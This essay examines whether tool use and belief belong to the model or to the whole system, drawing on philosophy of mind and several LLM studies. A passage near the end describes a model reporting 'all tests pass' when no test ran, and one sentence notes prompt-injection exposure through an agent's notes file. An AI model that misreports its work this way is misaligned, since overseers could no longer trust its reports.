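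The weights of gpt-oss and a sampling loop can produce the text of the Tokyo weather call, but sending the request requires a harness. If using a tool means getting something done with it, as a carpenter does with a saw, then neither the weights alone nor the weights with a sampler use tools.

The system that uses the tool is most naturally taken to be the model, sampler and harness together. It doesn't include the tool, just as a carpenter doesn't include the saw, because a system that contained its tools would be using a part of itself. Saying that "the model" uses a tool is shorthand for saying that this whole system does.

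*Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) applies a similar distinction to belief. In its example, Alice asks her friend Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and he says Burundi. She then asks BOT, a simple chatbot, and gets the same answer. Bob can check his answer on a map or with another person, but the model inside BOT only estimates which words are likely to follow the question in human text. Shanahan argues that knowing "Burundi" tends to follow those words is different from knowing where Burundi is. A model can also learn that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle", even though there is no fact about the world to know.

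According to Shanahan, the model inside a system that regularly consulted Wikipedia would still be a sequence predictor with no more access to the world than before, but the case for saying that the whole system has beliefs would be stronger.

Some readers took Shanahan's "Talking About Large Language Models" to mean that chatbots are just next-token predictors and so can't have beliefs. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan replied that he doesn't hold this view. He distrusts philosophical claims that give words such as "is" or "just" metaphysical significance, and prefers to ask when it is appropriate to use a word. He regretted writing that many tasks can be "reduced to" next-token prediction, and would now write "cast as".

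In his later paper, he sets out a hierarchy of systems in which the word "belief" needs fewer caveats at each level. He imagines asking a simple chatbot whether a particular pot is full of water, which it can't check by looking. The right-hand column of the table extends this example to the other levels.

| System | What it has | Can it find out whether the pot is full? |
|---|---|---|
| Bare model | A distribution over the next token | No |
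| Conversational agent | A sampling loop and turns with a user | Only by asking the user |
| Multimodal system | Images as input | Yes, if someone supplies a picture |
| System with tools | Actions such as fetching web pages or running Python | Yes, if a tool can reach a camera or sensor |
| Embodied system | A camera, and control of a robot or an avatar | Yes, by going to look |

Shanahan thinks the word "belief" originally applies to situations where someone finds something out and then changes what they say or do. A coding agent does this in a modest way when it runs a test, gets an unexpected failure and changes its edit. Shanahan attributes the capacity to check to the system, so he can accept that the model only predicts sequences without concluding that the agent does only that.

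### Moving the boundary

Moving the boundary of the system does not change the computation. Kellogg's April 2025 blog post *Inner Loop Agents* proposed treating an LLM that runs its own tools as a single entity. Its two diagrams show the same five boxes: a tokenizer, a neural network, a sampling step, a parser and a component that runs tools. The LLM's border encloses the first three boxes in one diagram and all five in the other.

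Commercial services offer both arrangements. Anthropic distinguishes client tools, which run in the developer's application, from server tools such as web search, which run on Anthropic's machines. According to Anthropic's *Server tools*, the identifier of a server call begins with a special prefix, so that developers can tell it from a call they must run themselves.

A user who gets a researched answer from such a service may say that the LLM searched the web, while a developer whose own program ran the search may say that the LLM only output a request for it. Both may be describing the same weights and token sequence. Where the parser runs affects privacy and who can block a call, but it can't show whether tool use is more than prediction. Kellogg also concludes that the important question is whether developers trained the model to use tools, not where the parser runs.

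Measured ability does depend on what is included in the system. *Six misconceptions about large language models* describes a 2024 trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors with conventional resources, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors with conventional resources. In a later trial, the doctor and the AI first assessed each case separately, and the AI then wrote a synthesis of the two assessments. Doctors' accuracy rose to between 82% and 85%, compared with 75% with conventional resources. When the system included a doctor, its performance depended heavily on how the doctor and the AI worked together.

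*Agentic Large Language Models* gives a similar example from Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Models that failed to coordinate on their own played reasonably well after researchers added explicit steps for reasoning and verification. Whether an LLM can play Hanabi therefore depends on whether "LLM" means the model alone or the system that includes those steps.

Responsibility can lie with someone other than the system that uses the tool. *Six misconceptions* cites a case in which Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer false information. The tribunal held the airline liable and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot could be separately responsible. A company can likewise be responsible for what its coding agent deletes, wherever engineers draw the boundary of the model.

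### Whether a tool can be part of a mind

Philosophers have a similar dispute about where a person's thinking ends. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, discuss the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into slots. Turning a shape by 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the imagination and about 300 on the screen, including the time to select the button. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape fits, as well as to move it into place. Clark and Chalmers argue that a process outside the head should count as thinking if it would count as thinking inside the head.

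Researchers studying Tetris distinguished epistemic actions, which change the world to help someone think, from pragmatic actions, which change it because the change itself is wanted. Tool calls divide roughly the same way. Printing a README file is epistemic, and deleting it is pragmatic. Running tests before any edit is normally epistemic too, because its purpose is to produce information.

Their best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. He wants to visit a museum, looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga wants to visit the same museum and remembers the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as Inga did, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. They list four features that make the case convincing:

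- Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant.
- The information in it is directly available without difficulty.
- He automatically endorses what he finds there.
- He consciously endorsed the information at some point in the past. Clark and Chalmers are less sure that this one is necessary.

A single call to a weather service doesn't fit the list. It is more like looking something up once in a guidebook, which Clark and Chalmers say would be a much weaker case. A file of notes that a coding agent reads before every task and always follows comes closer. But an agent that automatically endorses the file is also exposed to prompt injection through it. Clark and Chalmers raise the same problem when they ask whether Otto believes information someone else has put in his notebook, and they leave the question open.

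Khan and Lipizzi (2026), in *Memory in the Loop*, turned part of this list into a speed requirement for an agent's memory. Suppose memory may take up a share β of the agent's time, each reasoning step lasts r seconds, and each lookup takes c seconds. The number of lookups the agent can afford per step is

f = (β / (1 − β)) × (r / c).

With β = 0.1 and one-second steps, an agent can make about 950 lookups in a store inside its own program, at about 117 microseconds each, but only one in a store across a network, at 110 milliseconds. In an experiment with a fixed time budget for memory, slowing lookups from roughly the in-program speed to roughly the network speed raised the number of needlessly repeated actions from 0 to 7.2 out of 12.

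Fast access wasn't enough. In another experiment, agents saved up to 17 items but searched the store only once per run, and that search returned at most eight items. Every fact missing from an agent's answer was in the store but not in the search results. Khan and Lipizzi conclude that developers have to build regular checks of the store into the harness. Their best example is ordinary code that checks the store before every action.

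*The Library Theorem* (2026) also argues that a model with an indexed file system is a different cognitive system, rather than a model with a tool, but only if it consults the files. A model that ignores the index and answers from its weights gains nothing from it.

Clark and Chalmers give speed less weight. They imagine Inga's friend Lucy, whose connection to her own memory is slow, and say she still has beliefs as long as she can reach the information easily enough. Khan and Lipizzi's formula is therefore better suited to working memory, the small amount of information someone has in mind at one time. They classify Otto's notebook as long-term memory for this reason.

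The standard objection to the extended mind comes from Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*. They mock the theory with a riddle in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because "it was coupled to the mathematician". They argue that a close connection between two things doesn't make one part of the other, just as a nerve makes a muscle contract without being part of it. They also argue that a process is cognitive only if it involves content that doesn't depend on social convention. Words in a notebook get their meaning from convention, so the notebook fails this test.

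An agent's notes fail that test too. A deflationist can add that the notes can't extend the model's mind if it doesn't have one. Clark and Chalmers's argument starts from a person who already has beliefs, so it can't refute the deflationary claim by itself.

But a system can use tools without having a mind, and we can identify its parts without deciding whether it thinks. Brakes, for example, are part of a car because of what they do in it. Adams and Aizawa's objection also supports leaving the weather service outside the agent, since the agent can depend on the service without the service being part of it.

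### What the model is for

Even if the whole system uses the tool, someone could say that the model at its centre is just a next-token predictor. In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) give two arguments against this claim, one about function and one about explanation.

They begin by pushing the slogan further. If a model is just a token predictor because that is what really happens underneath, why not say that it is just a number cruncher? Underneath the predictions there is only linear algebra. Most people who use the slogan stop before this point, so they need a reason for stopping at tokens. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber suggest that the reason is training. Developers adjusted the numbers to make the model predict tokens, which makes it a token predictor and more than a number cruncher. Their first argument applies this reasoning again:

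1. A thing's function is what people designed or optimised it to do.
2. A new use alone doesn't change a function, but a new use followed by further optimisation does.
3. Pretraining optimises a model to predict tokens, so the model is more than a number cruncher.
4. Later training optimises it to answer questions, give advice and so on.
5. Therefore, the model is now more than a next-token predictor.

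Two household products illustrate the second premise. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner, but it became a toy after children started playing with it and the manufacturer added colours and moulds and sold it as one. WD-40 began as a way to displace water from machine parts. Many people use it as a lubricant, but the company seems to have left the basic formula largely unchanged. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber conclude that WD-40 is still "just a water displacer".

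Some tool-using models were trained to use tools, and others were not. The PaLM model in *ReAct* searched Wikipedia without any further training, so by this argument it was a text predictor that researchers used as a search agent. Search-R1's developers rewarded it for right answers found by searching, so it is more like a system made to search. Toolformer is harder to classify because its developers trained it to make tool calls, but selected those calls for how much they helped it predict text.

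The WD-40 example also shows that "just" rules out little here. WD-40 stops a hinge from squeaking, whatever its official function, and PaLM's searches likewise returned real articles. A label that comes from a product's history doesn't limit what people can do with the product, so even a model that is "just" a predictor in this sense could be the centre of a capable agent.

The argument also applies to whole systems. Willison built his small 2023 program to look things up, although he didn't train the model inside it. If design determines function, looking things up was the program's function from the start.

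A deflationist has a good reply to the premise about later training. In his 2022 paper, Shanahan argues that training on human ratings barely changes the account of what a model does. The model still models the distribution of words in human text, but now favours words that raters would approve of. He compares this to training an ordinary model on a larger collection of text that includes contributions from the raters. He also imagines raters training a model that starts by producing random output, over an impossibly long time, until it matches one that learned from text. He concludes that the finished product matters more than how developers made it.

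If that is right, a model's training history can't establish whether the model is only a predictor or something more, though many people who use the slogan rely on that history as evidence.

The comparison with a larger collection of text also applies too widely. Any program that gives probabilities for its next output perfectly predicts a large enough collection of its own outputs. This includes McGoldrick's second chess program, which picks the move most likely to win. If a collection of its own games makes that program a "next-move predictor", the term no longer distinguishes it from the program that imitates grandmasters.

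Another reply is that function and mechanism are different subjects. A chemist can agree that Play-Doh is now a toy and still give the same list of ingredients. Likewise, an engineer can agree that a model's function is to search and still maintain that it works by next-token prediction. This reply successfully defends the claim about implementation, but it doesn't justify the word "just", because a description of how the model works leaves out what it is for.

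The engineer can also answer the question about number crunching without mentioning training. The harness reads the model's tokens, not the matrix multiplications behind them, so tokens are a sensible place to stop. But the same reasoning supports other levels of description, since a weather service receives a request for Tokyo rather than the tokens. If a description is legitimate because another part of the system responds at that level, then "it requested the weather in Tokyo" is as legitimate as a list of tokens.

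### Genes, organisms and tool calls

In their argument about explanation, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber compare the slogan with the gene's-eye view of evolution, which Richard Dawkins popularised in *The Selfish Gene* and which holds that natural selection acts only on genes. They think the view appeals to people because it explains how organisms are assembled and passed on, and people are tempted to suppose that this explains everything.

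Critics of the view point out that genes have to work together in a genome. A selfish genetic element, for example, makes extra copies of itself and can disrupt the genome that contains it. Biologists can't describe this conflict at only one level. Development also depends on the organism's environment, not only its genes. The philosopher David Hull therefore distinguished replicators, the units that get copied, from interactors, the units that engage with the world and succeed or fail there.

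Grzankowski, Downes and Forber argue that next-token prediction explains how a text is assembled but omits the structure the model has learned. They imagine two models, one trained to answer questions about baseball and one to give baking advice. The first can list the pitchers who threw no-hitters in the 1970s but can't explain how to whisk an egg. Both models predict tokens, so next-token prediction can't explain the difference.

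They also point to a mathematical link between evolution and reinforcement learning. Suppose again that a model starts by searching 30% of the time, and that searching succeeds 80% of the time and guessing 30%. If each method grows in proportion to its success, the new share of searches is

p′ = 0.8p / (0.8p + 0.3(1 − p)).

The share rises from 30% to 53%, then to 75%, 89% and 96%. The same formula describes a population in which one type of animal leaves 0.8 offspring for every 0.3 left by the other. The formula simplifies how learning works, and it fits reward training better than pretraining, in which the model doesn't try anything out.

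The paper is about text, but its comparison suits tool use even better. Like an interactor, a call has to succeed or fail in the world, and the model didn't assemble the result that comes back. Tool use even has a rough counterpart to the selfish genetic element. In the training runs that Hao and colleagues studied, the marker that opens a tool call became more and more common until the outputs were no longer usable calls. To describe this as a failure, we have to refer to calls as well as tokens.

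The analogy is weaker against a careful deflationist, who can point out that the baseball model knows about baseball because it trained on text about baseball. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber also contrast LLMs with a simple predictor that uses only the previous token, but nobody who uses the slogan about current models means such a predictor. A model that uses the entire context may need to represent grammar, facts and tools to predict well.

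This reply makes the slogan easier to defend by making it less deflationary. If "next-token prediction" includes whatever structure the model has learned, then a model that only predicts tokens can still have learned how to find a bug.

### Words like "agent" and "belief"

Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, describe LLMs as machines for transforming tensors, which are arrays of numbers. In their view, words such as "belief" and "planning" are interpretations that people place on these operations, and add no mathematical detail. They call LLM systems "agentic" because the systems appear autonomous and goal-directed. They reserve "agential" for systems that produce and maintain themselves, which at present means living things.

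Their caution about the word "agent" is reasonable, since some broad definitions of it apply even to thermostats and soap bubbles. They also warn that the word can encourage misplaced trust and make it unclear who is responsible. But a system can run a test suite without maintaining itself, so their definition of agency doesn't settle whether LLM systems use tools. And although we can describe a matrix multiplication without the word "belief", the word might still help someone predict what the system will do.

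The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. It means treating something as a rational agent with beliefs and goals, and working out what such an agent would do. People take this stance towards ordinary devices when they say that a phone thinks they are in the car park. Shanahan considers such talk harmless with a phone but riskier with an LLM, because people may take it literally.

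Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested how well LLMs' beliefs predict their answers. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which condition in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. They gave the model 16 prompts for each case, some asking for a probability and others for a decision.

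Several of the prompts described the same decision in different words. Suppose a model puts the probability of kidney disease at 40%. It should recommend a test if the prompt sets the threshold at 33%, or if the prompt says a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm. It should also accept a bet that wins two points if the patient has the disease and loses one if not.

Smolin and Wilder represented the model's belief about each case as a single number z between 0 and 1. For each yes-or-no decision, they assumed that

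log odds of a yes = α + β × log odds of z,

where α and β are constants and β is positive, so a stronger belief always makes a yes more likely. They estimated z from some of the model's answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A single question asking for a probability provided over 90% of this predictive power in the best models.

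Less capable models were much harder to predict, which makes the result more informative. If the method found coherent beliefs in every model, its findings would be weak evidence that any of them had such beliefs.

The study also bears on which system has the belief. Smolin and Wilder sampled five pieces of reasoning about the same case from each of two models, then asked for a probability several times after each piece. About half the variation in the answers was due to which piece of reasoning preceded them. If these models have beliefs, the beliefs depend on the text in the context as well as on the weights.

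*Six misconceptions* is more cautious about such words. It denies that LLMs have unified beliefs or intentions, and recommends using these terms only for carefully specified functional roles. Smolin and Wilder's z is one such role. They acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything. They tested one-off decisions, so their results don't show that belief predicts what an agent will do over a hundred tool calls.

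### Why a coding agent ran the tests first

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a function that misreads dates. The agent first runs the project's tests with `pytest`, a Python testing program. One test fails, and the agent then edits the function. Why did it run the tests before editing?

The token-level explanation is that a call to run the tests was likely in that context. With invented numbers, the model might have given a probability of 0.97 to opening a tool call, 0.99 to naming the `shell` tool and 0.80 to the command `pytest`. The probability of that exact call was their product, 0.77. The command `python -m pytest`, which would have run the same tests, had a probability of 0.15, so the probability of a call to run the tests with either command was 0.91.

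As with the renamed search tool, the two commands are the same action only in a description above the level of tokens. Anyone who asks why the agent "ran the tests" is already using such a description.

A goal-based explanation is that the agent ran the tests to find out what was broken before changing anything. This doesn't require the agent to want anything, because a goal here can simply be a pattern of behaviour in which the agent tends to do what will produce missing information and stops once it has it.

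Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, give two conditions under which a low-level explanation makes a mental one unnecessary. The two explanations must be incompatible, and the low-level one must be better. The researchers doubt that "it's just predicting the next token" usually meets either condition. Most people accept that a person's action can be explained by both neurons and reasons, so the two kinds of explanation can be compatible. The next-token explanation uses fewer concepts, but it fits every possible output equally well, so it doesn't predict which one will appear.

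The agent may begin with a test run out of habit rather than because of the goal. Perhaps its training rewarded many attempts that began this way, and it now does so whether or not it needs the results. The table lists some changes to the task that would help distinguish these explanations.

| Change to the task | If the agent runs tests to find out what is broken | If the agent runs tests out of habit |
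|---|---|---|
| The user includes the latest test results in the request | It usually goes straight to the edit | It runs the tests again |
| The request is to correct a spelling mistake in the README | It doesn't run the tests | It runs the tests |
| `pytest` is not installed | It looks for another way to reproduce the fault | It gets an error and starts editing |
| The tests show that the fault is in a different function | It edits that function | It edits the function the user named |

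"It predicts the next token" and "it multiplies matrices" are both compatible with every cell in the table. In each row, a developer could compute the exact probabilities by running the model on the changed prompt, and this would be more accurate than either explanation. But it would only measure what the model does in that row, and the developer would have to run the model again for the next row.

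Either column could be wrong about a particular agent. Guo and colleagues found agents whose tool calls had little effect on their answers, which looks more like habit. An agent might also run the tests to get information in one project and out of habit in another. The harness could also be responsible. If a developer has written code that runs the tests at the start of every task, that code explains why they run, and the model's probabilities are irrelevant.

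For other questions, the token-level explanation is better. Sampling explains why one run used `pytest` and another used `python -m pytest`. The goal of finding a fault doesn't explain why an agent would add a key like `oldText2` to an edit in Pi.

A model's training can also matter more when an agent only reports running the tests. *Deflating Deflationism* accepts that training on human descriptions of experience may fully explain why a model claims to have experiences, and that this explanation competes with the idea that it really has them. Similarly, if a model writes "all tests pass" but the log contains no test run, the better explanation is that reports on finished work often contain those words.

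The word "just" is justified when it rules out a specific alternative. Suppose a project's instructions for agents include a line saying to run the tests before every edit. A developer might say that the agent ran the tests just because of that line. This denies that the agent was looking for the fault, and the developer can check by deleting the line. If the agent still runs the tests when it lacks the results and skips them when it already has the results, the developer was wrong. The developer can't check in the same way whether the agent was just predicting the next token, because that claim doesn't identify an instruction to delete.
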